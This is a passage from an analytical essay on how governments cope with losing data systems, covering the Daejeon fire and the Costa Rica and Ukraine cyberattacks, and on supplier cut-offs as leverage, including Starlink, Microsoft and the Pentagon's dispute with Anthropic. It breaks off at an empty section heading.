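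Information probably adds most to state capacity in taxation, benefits and conscription. Finding and checking people is a large part of the work in tax and benefits, and a tax office that knows who owns a house can send a bill the same day. Information probably adds much less in services that depend on skilled work, such as education, because knowing where its schools are does little to help a ministry teach students.

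Large surveys need lasting political support. France's had to continue through four changes of regime between 1807 and 1848. The Liberian notices needed less lasting support because they were cheap and quickly recovered their cost. It also helps if powerful people want the information for themselves. Chile's landowners had feared that statistics would lead to higher taxes, but by the late 1860s many thought better figures would make crop prices more predictable, and their association pressed officials to collect more. Argentina's industrialists cooperated most with data collection in industries where protective tariffs had risen.

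All this evidence comes from states that gained information or already had it. A state that loses information may end up with less capacity than it started with, because it may by then have too few inspectors to manage without the records. Chile's handwritten books, however, would have survived even if the tax authority had lost every computer, because the firms kept them.

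## What happens when a government loses its data or systems

On 26 September 2025, a battery fire in Daejeon took down more than a third of the systems in South Korea's three national data centres. The government kept functioning, but it needed 95 days to restore everything it could, and it lost some files permanently. Attackers have caused similar outages in Costa Rica and Ukraine. All three states survived, so the cases are most useful for showing what makes such a loss more or less severe.

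### The fire in Daejeon

The fire at the Daejeon data centre broke out during work to move its lithium batteries from the server rooms to the basement, which was meant to prevent fires. The National Information Resources Service, which runs the centre, decided on the move after a 2022 fire at a private data centre cut off KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. State auditors later found that the contractor had illegally subcontracted the job to firms not registered for electrical work, which took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). The fire service had wanted to inspect the centre five months before the fire, but an official refused because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

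The fire destroyed one server room and the 96 systems in it. Staff shut down the rest to protect them from the heat, so most of the systems that went offline were undamaged. The government first counted 647 affected systems, but it had no complete list for nearly two weeks, until it recovered N-TOPS, the software it used to track the others. The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reported that the government then raised the count to 709 on 9 October.

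### What people and officials could not do

The main public website for official documents, Government24, went down with the rest. One person had to postpone a moving contract because they had no copy of their residence registration, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center* (2025). Banks check customers' identities against government systems, so they had trouble opening accounts by phone. Families struggled to book cremations. The state procurement platform stopped taking bids and orders, which delayed contracts for everything from goods to construction.

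Officials' email failed, and they used private messaging apps until it came back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. A notice at the government complex in Seoul told visitors and staff that mobile passes would not open the entrance.

Many services had a fallback. The Ministry of Justice sent people who needed immigration certificates to their local immigration office and waived the fee, according to its public notice *국가정보자원관리원 화재 관련 출입국 사실증명 발급 안내* (2025). On 1 October, 546 systems were still down. Officials had found alternatives for 267, but about 150 that the public used had none, The Asia Business Daily reported.

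The data lost permanently was in G-Drive, where officials stored their working files online. It held 858 terabytes and had no external backup. Officials said it was too big to back up, but commercial data centres routinely store far more. About 125,000 people used it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. Another report put the number affected at 191,000, perhaps because it counted everyone with an account.

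The government had told officials to keep their files on G-Drive instead of their own computers, as Tom's Hardware noted in *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way*. This advice is sensible if the government backs up the drive. The Ministry of Personnel Management reportedly kept all its files there and lost the most. The interior ministry believed final reports had survived, because officials also file those in a separate approval system. If so, ministries still have records of their decisions but have lost many of the drafts, notes and figures behind them, which will make some decisions harder to defend or revise.

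The data centre put the damage at 59.7 billion won. The auditors commissioned a wider estimate that included costs to society and came to 351.1 billion won, about $260 million. That is nearly six times as much, but only about $5 for each person in the country. An estimate like this can't capture everything, and eight years of somebody's working notes are hard to price. Even so, the fire was a serious nuisance rather than a threat to the state, partly because more than half of the systems were in the other two centres, which kept running.

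### Why recovery took 95 days

Two days after the fire, the interior ministry expected to restore the 96 destroyed systems in about two weeks. Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that the ministry raised its estimate to up to a month the next day. By the evening of day 13, it had restored 167 systems, or 25.8% of the 647 it then knew about. All the systems it ranked as most important were back by 31 October. The last three of the 709 systems returned on 29 December, a day before the government declared the recovery complete.

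Nearly all the destroyed systems had backups, so the data was mostly safe, but the systems had nowhere to run. A backup is only a copy of the data, so engineers must still find computers, install the software and reconnect the system to everything it works with. A standby server is already set up and can take over quickly. Only 28 of the 647 systems had one, and none of the 96 destroyed systems did, according to The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). Another 19 had a live copy of their data but no standby server.

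The government had known about this weakness. It had built a backup centre in Gongju by May 2023 but never opened it, and most of the money for its equipment went unspent. The National AI Strategy Committee's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), an official review of the disaster, found that one body with systems at Daejeon had asked in March 2024 for a standby system for its most important one. The data centre refused a month later because the government had not yet chosen a standard design.

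The order of repairs made the disruption worse. The centre's emergency manual set no target times for recovery, so staff began with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. The auditors counted 58 systems that should have come first, and 12 of those took more than three weeks to restore. Undamaged systems also had to wait if they depended on systems in another room. The Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025) reports that the minister gave this as a reason for the slow progress.

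In the earlier bargaining model, the daily loss was constant, but after the fire it was highest in the first days and fell as officials found other ways to work and important systems came back. Most people probably never missed the systems restored in the final weeks, such as support for officials' remote-working centres. Saying that the outage lasted 95 days therefore makes it sound worse than it was for most of the public.

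### Counting diseases with phones and web forms

The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency set up one of the quickest replacements. Doctors normally report infectious diseases to local health centres, which forward the reports to the agency through a national computer system. The fire disabled that system until 28 October.

The agency split the work by urgency. It turned its public telephone hotline into a reporting line for the most dangerous diseases, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome. Diseases like measles and chickenpox had too many cases to handle by phone, so within 24 hours the agency built a form for them on Naver Forms, a free web tool from a large Korean internet company. Doctors phoned or faxed the health centres, whose staff filled in the form. For diseases such as flu, which the agency follows through a sample of clinics, the clinics uploaded spreadsheets through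 Google Forms.

After the system came back, health centres entered the reports from the outage into it, and the agency compared these records with those from the Naver form. The form had captured 3,913 cases of 21 diseases, or 95% of the 4,098 in the restored system. The agency also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of disease totals.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. It measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and here each list had one total per disease. Chickenpox had well over 1,600 cases on both lists, while cholera had one on both. Almost any reporting system that distinguished common diseases from rare ones would have produced a high correlation. If the form had recorded exactly half the cases of every disease, the correlation would have been a perfect 1. If it had missed all 401 hepatitis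 C cases and its other totals had stayed the same, the correlation would still have been about 0.98.

The totals are more useful. The form recorded 350 of the 401 hepatitis C cases and 84 of the 98 whooping cough cases. The agency thinks some of the difference came from cases that laboratories confirmed later, which is plausible. For cholera, typhoid and most of the other diseases, the two counts were within a few cases of each other.

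Even the 95% figure is uncertain. The form did not collect names, so nobody could check whether the two lists contained the same patients, and a duplicate could have hidden a missed case. The restored records also came from the reports that doctors had made during the outage. If a doctor gave up on the fax machine and reported nothing, the case would probably be missing from both lists. The agency did not compare the figures by day or region, and it had no measure of how fast it responded to outbreaks or whether anyone's health suffered. The lack of data on response speed is a large gap because disease surveillance is largely meant to make responses faster.

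The web form still worked well for something built in a day, partly because the agency already had a staffed hotline, doctors already had a legal duty to report, and health-centre workers knew which facts mattered. The lost system was also unusually easy to replace, because the agency mainly needed new information, such as current measles cases. A pension office also needs old records, such as what someone earned in 1994, and a new web form can't recover those.

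### Costa Rica, 2022

In April 2022 a criminal group called Conti broke into the computer systems of Costa Rica's finance ministry. It used ransomware, software that encrypts files so their owner cannot read them, and demanded $10 million, later $20 million. The government refused to pay. In May the new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency.

The ministry's online tax system was down until mid-June and its customs system until late June, roughly two months each. The ministry postponed tax deadlines, and customs officers went back to paper forms and email, which left containers waiting at the ports. The ministry also could not run the government payroll properly and reused earlier pay data, so thousands of teachers were underpaid or not paid at all.

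At the end of May, another group, Hive, attacked the social security fund that runs the public hospitals. The fund switched off its digital patient records, and doctors used paper records instead. Tens of thousands of appointments did not take place. The fund restored its systems in stages.

Business groups estimated the losses from the customs failure at up to $30 million a day. Over two months that would come to nearly $2 billion, or almost 3% of Costa Rica's annual output. The estimate is probably much too high, because delaying a shipment costs less than losing it and customs officers got faster at the paper procedure. Most people also seem to have paid their taxes late rather than not at all, since Costa Rica ended 2022 with revenue comfortably above its non-interest spending.

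That doesn't refute the earlier tax model, in which losing wage records made evasion profitable for everyone. Taxpayers in Costa Rica had good reason to think the ministry would get its records back and check. Employers and banks also kept their own records throughout. A government with no prospect of recovering its data would have been in a much weaker position.

### Ukraine, December 2024

On 19 December 2024, a cyberattack took down the state registers run by Ukraine's justice ministry, which record births, deaths, marriages, companies, and the ownership of land and buildings. Ukraine blamed Russia. A pro-Russian hacking group said it had copied the data and then deleted it, along with backups on servers in Poland. The ministry nevertheless restored the data from backup copies, starting with the most important registers, and had the rest working by about 20 January 2025.

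Registry offices recorded births, deaths and marriages on paper and entered them later. Property sales were harder to handle this way because in Ukraine a buyer generally becomes the owner only when the sale goes into the register. If a notary recorded a sale on paper and updated the register in January, the seller might have sold the same flat to someone else or lost it to a creditor in the meantime. Much of the property market therefore had to wait. Services that relied on the registers also stopped working in Diia, the government's phone app.

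There is no widely accepted figure for the cost. The outage was about half as long as Costa Rica's, and the paper fallback worked well for family events, but the attack hit the records that people use to prove what they own. The intruder may also have changed some entries before deleting others, so engineers had to check the data as well as restore it. South Korea's engineers had to clean dust off their servers after the fire, but they had no reason to suspect that the data had been altered.

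### What decides the damage

A government that loses its only copy of its data may be unable to recover it. When attackers encrypted an Indonesian national data centre in June 2024, officials admitted that 98% of the data there had no backup. The attackers had demanded $8 million, but they later apologised and released the decryption key for free, which other governments cannot count on. By 13 July the government had restored 86 public services at 16 institutions, according to Tempo's *86 Public Services in Indonesia Have Been Restored* (2024).

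Once a copy exists, the time needed to substitute it for the original depends largely on how much the government has paid to have equipment ready. For 2026, South Korea budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems in two places at once, and 94 billion to give 121 others a live copy of their data. Running a system in two places costs about twenty times as much per system, although the 13 are presumably larger. Together the two programmes cost nearly as much as the estimated damage from the fire. This may help explain why officials kept postponing the spending, although the equipment should last for years and the next failure might come at a worse time.

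The expensive kind of protection makes sense only for systems that people cannot do without for a day. The National AI Strategy Committee proposed limiting downtime to one hour for the population register, 3 to 12 hours for essential public services such as disease reporting, and one to five days for ministries' documents and budgets. These limits are still targets. As of September 2026, the government planned to finish recovery arrangements for 97 main systems by 2028 and close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도* (Han, 2026).

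Spare computers are of little use without people who know how the systems fit together. The South Korean data agency had about 300 officials and relied on roughly 1,000 contractors, and one of its former heads said that government pay made good engineers hard to hire. It also helps to practise recovery. The state company that runs South Korea's nuclear plants tests its recovery site by cutting the power to its own headquarters without warning. Most ministers would probably be reluctant to approve such a test for the pension system, but it is much better to discover a missing standby system in a test than in a real failure.

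Paper and telephones can keep a government working for a while, provided that someone still knows how to use them and there is not too much to process. But paper records can also be destroyed, and after unrest in Nepal in September 2025 they were harder to recover than digital ones. Arsonists destroyed every case file at the district court in Tanahun, along with its computers. Within days the court was registering marriages and handling urgent petitions through handwritten notices, but it could not begin scheduling ordinary hearings until mid-November, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Courts ravaged by arson and vandalism resume limited services amid severe losses* (2025). The unrest also destroyed the Supreme Court's computer system. By late October a court spokesman said that servers across the country had fully recovered, according to eKantipur's *Supreme Court's 'digital system', closed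 since 24 Bhadra, fully 'recovered'* (2025).

Errors also do much more harm in some kinds of record than in others. A disease count that misses 5% of cases will still reveal most outbreaks. If a land register lost 5% of its titles, one owner in twenty would struggle to prove that they owned their house, and other people would have a reason to claim it. Officials can estimate a crop or a tax bill and correct it later, but they can't estimate who owns a field. Records that prove rights therefore seem to deserve the most protection, even if people consult them less often than a government website.

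South Korea's emergency measures also depended heavily on companies. Naver and Google owned the web forms, and other companies owned the messaging apps that officials used when their email failed. The government restored most systems inside the Daejeon centre but moved 16 to a cloud in Daegu that it shares with private firms, and it plans to move its less secret data to private clouds. These clouds may well be safer than the old server rooms in Daejeon. Relying on companies worked in 2025 because they were unaffected by the fire and willing to help. A government can't count on either condition if its supplier is the one cutting it off.

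## Whether companies and foreign states can use access as leverage

Since early 2025, suppliers have deliberately cut off or restricted access for two armies, a court prosecutor and a military intelligence unit. In most of these cases, a government wanted the cut-off and a company carried it out. The harm depended mainly on how quickly the target could get a similar service elsewhere. The American government has also retaliated against one of its own suppliers for setting conditions.

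### How exposed European and British governments are

In April 2026 the Future of Technology Institute, a Brussels think tank that wants Europe to rely less on American technology, published a study of the cloud services that defence ministries use in the 27 EU countries and Britain. Desmarais reports in *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns* that the researchers read procurement notices for contracts worth more than €143,000 and searched defence websites for words such as "cloud", "Microsoft" and "Oracle". They rated 16 countries, including Germany, Poland and Britain, at high risk of a "kill switch", an American order that shuts off their service. They rated seven more, including France and Italy, at medium risk because European contractors had built those countries' clouds on American technology. Only Austria seemed largely independent, and the researchers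 found too little about the other four countries to judge.

A high-risk rating means that a ministry's systems depend directly on American firms or may not work without them, according to *Europe's armed forces are too reliant on US cloud providers, report finds* (Sawers, 2026). The rating doesn't show what would stop working, so a ministry that uses Microsoft for email could get the same rating as one that keeps its battle plans on Microsoft's servers. The study's list of suppliers, which a mailing-list user called antonio reposted in *Cloud Defence, an exposed European flank*, shows that Denmark, Finland and Slovenia also use SitaWare, a Danish system for commanding troops, but all three still count as high-risk. The researchers call their count conservative because many defence contracts are secret.

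The study cites a Swedish estimate, which suggests that American cloud software would keep working for up to 30 days after sanctions, until the licences expired. South Korea needed 95 days to restore its own systems, even with its suppliers' help, so a ministry that started looking for a replacement when sanctions began would probably not have one ready in time. Some ministries use "air-gapped" versions, which have no connection to the provider's global network. These should keep working longer, but they would not receive the provider's security updates.

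Many European governments now say they want digital sovereignty, the practical ability to run their essential digital systems without another party's consent. American companies have responded by selling "sovereign" clouds that keep data in Europe under local supervision. FOTI's director, Cori Crider, calls this "sovereign-washing" because sanctions would stop the companies from updating the software. RUSI's *European Cloud Adoption for National Security*, a British think-tank paper that Amazon supported, argues that commercial clouds make a state more resilient. The best example is Ukraine, which copied important government registers to foreign clouds early in the war, where Russian missiles could not reach them.

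British public bodies also buy a great deal from American cloud companies, although estimates of how much vary widely. Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?* used purchasing data on more than 1,100 public bodies and found that 95% of them spent money on the big American clouds in 2023–24, or 99% including software that runs on those clouds. It put the spending at £9.9 billion, more than half of what the public sector paid its 150 largest technology suppliers. That figure almost certainly overstates cloud spending, because it includes payments to resellers such as Capgemini, which also sell consultancy. A government blog post, *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025), puts cloud spending at just over £1 billion a year, which is less than Computer Weekly counted for the Ministry of Defence alone.

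A later survey, Computer Weekly's *Data dive*, examined the public internet records of 19 government departments and 10 councils. All but one relied on at least one supplier subject to American law, but about two-thirds of the 2,823 connections led to equipment the government runs itself. The American companies mostly handle incoming traffic, such as email and web requests, so a cut-off might leave a department with working computers that the public could not reach.

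### Starlink and the Russian army

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has never been on official sale in Russia. Russian soldiers in Ukraine used terminals that suppliers had imported through third countries and registered to front men. The soldiers relied on these terminals for internet access at the front and to relay drone video, and in late 2025 they began attaching them to drones. A drone with a Starlink terminal resists jamming, and its operator can steer it by live video from far away. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) gives the example of the Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, with an average range of 30 kilometres. With Starlink, such drones helped Russia attack vehicles on a main supply road up to 100 kilometres behind the front in January 2026.

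Ukraine asked SpaceX to stop Russian use of Starlink. *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) describes how the block worked. Ukrainian users registered their terminals through a military platform or the government's phone app, and SpaceX disabled every other terminal in Ukraine. It also made terminals disconnect above 90 kilometres an hour so that they would be useless on attack drones. SpaceX began blocking Russian users on 1 February and had cut off unregistered terminals by 5 February.

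SpaceX made no demand of Russia, so it was denying access rather than bargaining over it. The company also had little to lose, because Russia was not an official customer and had no obvious way to punish SpaceX that it did not already have reason to use.

### How much ground the cut-off was worth

Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gain since June 2023, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP in BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, whose maps AFP used, thought the Ukrainians were probably taking advantage of the Starlink block. However, Kyiv and military analysts agreed that Russia had controlled 72 of the 201 square kilometres, while only Moscow claimed that it had controlled the other 129. Some of the advance may therefore have been into land that Russia never held.

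Some of the gains may not have been recent either. Gwara Media's *AFP says Ukraine made fasted gains since 2023 last week* quotes a Ukrainian soldier who laughed at the news because his side had liberated the settlements in his area two months earlier. Serhiy Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, claimed that Russian assaults had stopped in many areas, but RFE/RL could not verify this. Ukraine's commander-in-chief claimed gains of 400 square kilometres since the end of January. Estimates from people in the war are useful, but both sides have good reason to exaggerate.

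Independent mappers disagreed on which side was advancing. Kyiv Post reported that the Institute for the Study of War calculated a net Ukrainian gain of nearly 33 square kilometres between 14 and 20 February and another 57 the following week. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, estimated that Russia captured 21 square kilometres between 16 and 22 February, down from 90 in a week at the end of January, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow’s territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia’s invasion* (2026).

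The Starlink cut-off also wasn't the only cause of Ukraine's gains. *Ukrainian battlefield gains expose Russia's communications problems* (Sedlák, 2026) notes that the first reports of new Ukrainian offensives came shortly before it. On 10 February, Russia's own government began slowing Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers also relied on. Losing Starlink doesn't seem to have crippled the whole Russian army either, since its troops were still advancing near Sloviansk and had just captured the town of Shakhove, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*.

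The block probably helped Ukraine take or hold some tens of square kilometres that month, and perhaps more. Even the full 201 square kilometres would be only about 0.03% of the country. The damage to Russia's long-range drone strikes is better established, because the strikes depended directly on the connection. That damage may have mattered more than the land.

### How far Russia adapted

Russia replaced the basic service within days, but ten months later it still had nothing as good as Starlink. By 9 February it was sending the front large numbers of terminals that used its own Yamal and Express satellites. These satellites orbit much higher than Starlink's, so signals take longer and the terminals need larger antennas and more power. Some units put antennas on the roofs of tall buildings, where Ukrainian drones could easily find them. Others tried to recruit Ukrainians to register Starlink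 terminals for them, but SpaceX could still see that a terminal was on the Russian side of the front.

In March, the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak guessed that Ukraine had "about a three-month window" before Russia scaled up a solution to the Starlink shutdown (Kitachayev, 2026, *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?*). He was roughly right about terminals, since by May reports described large deliveries of new Russian ones. But Russia lost ground overall in April, for the first time since summer 2024, which Sedlák attributes mainly to its communications problems. Sedlák thinks Russia may take years to match what Starlink gave it.

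Russia's intended replacement is Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites like Starlink's. It launched the first 16 on 24 March, but only 12 had reached their planned height by the end of August. Those 12 gave Russian forces in Ukraine two periods of connection a day, totalling up to an hour and a half, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 31, 2026* (2026). In November Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*, 2026). Militarnyi's *Russia Already Using Rassvet Satellite Communication System Over Ukraine* (2026) adds that it was helping strike drones hit their targets. Brief periods of connection can be enough for drone strikes planned around them, but not for infantry who need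 to communicate whenever they come under attack.

SpaceX's block on Russian military use of Starlink applied in Ukraine but not everywhere. Militarnyi's *Russia’s Africa Corps Uses Starlink in Mali Despite No Official Launch* (2026) reported in December that Russian forces in Mali were communicating over Starlink.

### When Ukraine's own connection slowed down

The February block made Ukraine's position more precarious in one respect, because Ukraine now needed the American government's consent as well as SpaceX's. Its own fast drones could ignore the speed limit because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which the company provides under government contracts, mostly with the Pentagon.

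On the night of 13–14 October, Ukrainian drones began losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80, then rose again, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Slower drones are easier to shoot down, and one commander said his unit lost over $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*, cites an open-source intelligence project that recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment on the first day than the previous month's average. Hits also vary with weather and targets, so one day's count is weak evidence of the exact size of the fall, but Ukrainian operators described serious problems too.

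The order to limit SpaceX's Starshield service for Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to two American officials and a Western one cited in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). At the time, Washington was pressing Kyiv to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", and a senior official denied that President Trump had personally asked for it, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026). A malfunction seems unlikely, given how the limits changed. They ended on 24 October, but by 12 November Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said they were back along the front line and over occupied territory. By late November they applied only over occupied territory, according to military sources cited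 in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

Ukraine already could not use Starshield against targets inside Russia. Hourani (2026), in *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack*, reported Zelensky's argument that extending part of this ban to occupied land treated that land as if it were no longer Ukraine's. Zelensky could do little except object in public. Ukraine had around 200,000 Starlink terminals by autumn 2025, and Kuragina writes that an independent satellite network would take years to build. She thinks the realistic alternative is to combine several kinds of communication with drones that need less steering.

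Russia gained some relief from the strikes, but it is less clear what Washington gained. If Washington wanted Ukraine to spare the refineries, the return of the limits suggests that the October limits hadn't fully worked. The graduated limits do show how finely a provider can control access, since Washington could raise the pressure on Ukraine without causing a collapse that it presumably did not want.

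Bremmer used Starlink in Ukraine as his leading example of a company with power over states. In 2026 the company twice restricted an army's access, and each time a state seems to have wanted the restriction.

### Satellite images in March 2025

The United States had interrupted Ukraine's access to information once before. After Trump and Zelensky argued in the Oval Office on 28 February 2025, it paused military aid and intelligence sharing. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that Ukrainian users had lost access to a US government programme that shares commercial satellite images.

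The US government decided to suspend the Ukrainian accounts in a programme that it ran and paid for, though news reports often describe this as Maxar cutting Ukraine off, and both Desmarais and Sawers list it among examples of the kill switch. Maxar said its other customer programmes had not changed. Ukraine could therefore still look for images elsewhere, and European governments and companies offered some help.

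The pause lasted about a week. At talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States said it would immediately resume aid and intelligence. This looks like the clearest success for leverage of these cases, but Washington was withholding weapons as well as information, and nobody can separate their effects. During the pause, Russia also retook most of the land that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region. The Ukrainians there were already in trouble, so it is hard to know how much the missing images mattered.

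### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. By May, Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and was using Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

Crider cites this as proof that the United States has already used the kill switch. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the company never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's "disconnection". Both accounts can be true, because the official lost his email but the court kept its own. Smith's account doesn't make clear who disconnected the official. However, Microsoft may have had little choice, because companies that break American sanctions risk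 heavy penalties.

Khan replaced his email quickly, but the court took longer to make itself less vulnerable. In late October 2025, it confirmed that it would move from Microsoft's office software to openDesk, an open-source package from ZenDiS, a company owned by the German government. Because the software is open source, the court can keep running its copy if a supplier leaves. But the court still can't provide sanctioned judges with working credit cards. One French judge there has described losing accounts with several American companies and having trouble with ordinary banking.

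The sanctions had not changed the court's decisions by that summer, when its judges refused Israel's request to withdraw the warrants. Microsoft gained nothing from the affair, and it lost a customer and alarmed others. Computer Weekly reports that Dutch lawmakers responded by asking their government to move to 30% Dutch or European cloud services by 2029. In June 2025, French senators asked Microsoft whether it could guarantee to keep European data from the American government. It declined to give the guarantee, according to The Brussels Times' *US tech 'kill switch' risks undermining majority of EU defence systems* (2026).

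### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

Microsoft cut off part of another government's service later that year, this time by its own decision. In August 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Some of Microsoft's employees and investors were already protesting about its work for the Israeli military. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, reviewed its own business records, without looking at the customer's files, and said it had found evidence supporting parts of the reports. On 25 September it announced it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

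The unit is said to have moved the recordings, as much as 8 petabytes of data, out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first reports, more than a month before Microsoft acted, and to have planned to store them with Amazon. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military confirmed this. For comparison, RUSI's *Cloud Capabilities and Obstacles to Adoption for NATO* puts the Israeli military's data on a single provider's servers at 13.6 petabytes. An Israeli security official said Microsoft's decision had not damaged the military's capabilities. Officials would probably say this in any case, but it is plausible here because the unit had so much warning.

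Microsoft could stop hosting Israel's recordings of phone calls, but it could not make Israel stop recording. Ending the hosting may have been all that Microsoft wanted, and it kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. A single company's refusal achieves little when a rival sells much the same thing and the customer has time to switch.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and the company's AI model, Claude, came into use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

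The Pentagon argued that Congress and military commanders, rather than a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. It said it had no plans for either of the barred uses. It also argued that a company with such strong views might tamper with its model or switch it off during an operation. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough to select targets alone, and that existing law did too little to stop agencies from using AI to build detailed profiles of Americans from data they could lawfully buy. The company told a court that it could not alter or shut down the copies of Claude on classified networks. If so, Anthropic could withhold only new versions and support, which gave it much less control over its customer than SpaceX had over either army.

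On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying. It ordered its offices to remove the products within 180 days but allowed exemptions for critical work with no alternative.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation against Anthropic for criticising the government in public. The same court ruled against the government again in August. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law, because it gave more weight to the military's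 control over its AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September it ruled for the government by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). Because the cases concern separate legal powers, Anthropic can win in California and still be shut out of Pentagon work.

Replacing Claude took longer than ordering its removal. The United States attacked Iran the day after Trump's announcement, and its forces reportedly still used Claude in the operation. OpenAI had agreed on the night of the announcement to supply its models for classified work, and by May the Pentagon had similar agreements with several other companies, including Google. But staff still had to test the new models and rebuild the tools they had made around Claude. The Pentagon's deadline implies that it expected this to take up to six months. The cost of the change is harder to establish, because much of it is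 staff time, which no contract records. The contract's $200 million ceiling only limits what the Pentagon might have paid Anthropic.

Anthropic told the court that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Its annualised revenue nevertheless grew from about $14 billion in February to about $30 billion in April. In the earlier bargaining model, the designation was a severe punishment that the company could afford. The Pentagon could also withstand losing Anthropic because it had other suppliers, so neither side's threat was strong enough to make the other give in. OpenAI probably gained the most. It accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes and said its agreement still ruled out the same two uses.

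The government still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, a model capable of hacking that Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. A designation is therefore a weaker sanction against a company that has something no rival can offer, even when the United States imposes it.

### Which governments can answer a provider

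The United States can counter pressure from almost any provider on its own territory. It can buy from a competitor, as the Pentagon did, impose sanctions, cancel contracts or change the rules. Courts may limit the punishments, but they can't make the Pentagon buy a product it dislikes. China can do at least as much to its own companies, as its treatment of Alibaba showed.

Russia could not punish SpaceX, but it had the satellites, engineers and money to get a poor replacement working within days and the beginnings of a better one within a year. Most countries at war would have had far fewer resources. Ukraine was in the weakest position of any state in these cases, because it had no equal substitute for Starshield and any retaliation would have endangered its supply of American weapons, which it needed even more.

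Israel avoided the effects of Microsoft's decision because it could apparently move its data to another American company. Switching companies would not have helped if Washington had given the order, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have to obey American sanctions. Likewise, a European ministry that spreads its systems over three American clouds is well protected against a dispute with one company, but hardly at all against the American government. In mid-2026, American export controls cut European researchers and public agencies off from new AI models three days after their release, and access returned only around 1 July.

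European governments can replace some systems more easily than others. Austria's armed forces have reportedly moved 16,000 workstations off Microsoft Office, but specialised military systems would take much longer to replace. The EU could also retaliate by fining American companies or restricting their access to its market, though whether it would do so in a crisis is doubtful while most of its members depend on the United States for defence.

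Britain has a smaller market and the same dependence on American defence. Stan (2026) reports in *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* that the country's competition regulator found that Amazon and Microsoft had entrenched power in the cloud market, but the regulator chose voluntary commitments over binding rules.

The EU is considering certification rules that directly address foreign orders. At the second proposed level, a provider and its subcontractors would have to be based in the EU and guarantee that no foreign actor could disrupt the service or make them follow foreign sanctions, according to the law firm Freshfields. A European company might keep that promise if it had no American parent and could run its software without American updates. FOTI's ratings suggest that few defence ministries have such a supplier today.

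## Whether pooling government data concentrates power within the state

Using only domestic suppliers would protect a government from foreign orders, but it would not settle who inside the government may use the data. Agencies have usually kept their records separate, partly out of habit and partly because the law requires it. Since early 2025 the Trump administration has tried to combine many of these records, and the resulting lawsuits are the best current evidence on whether separation restrains a government.

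### How separate databases restrain officials

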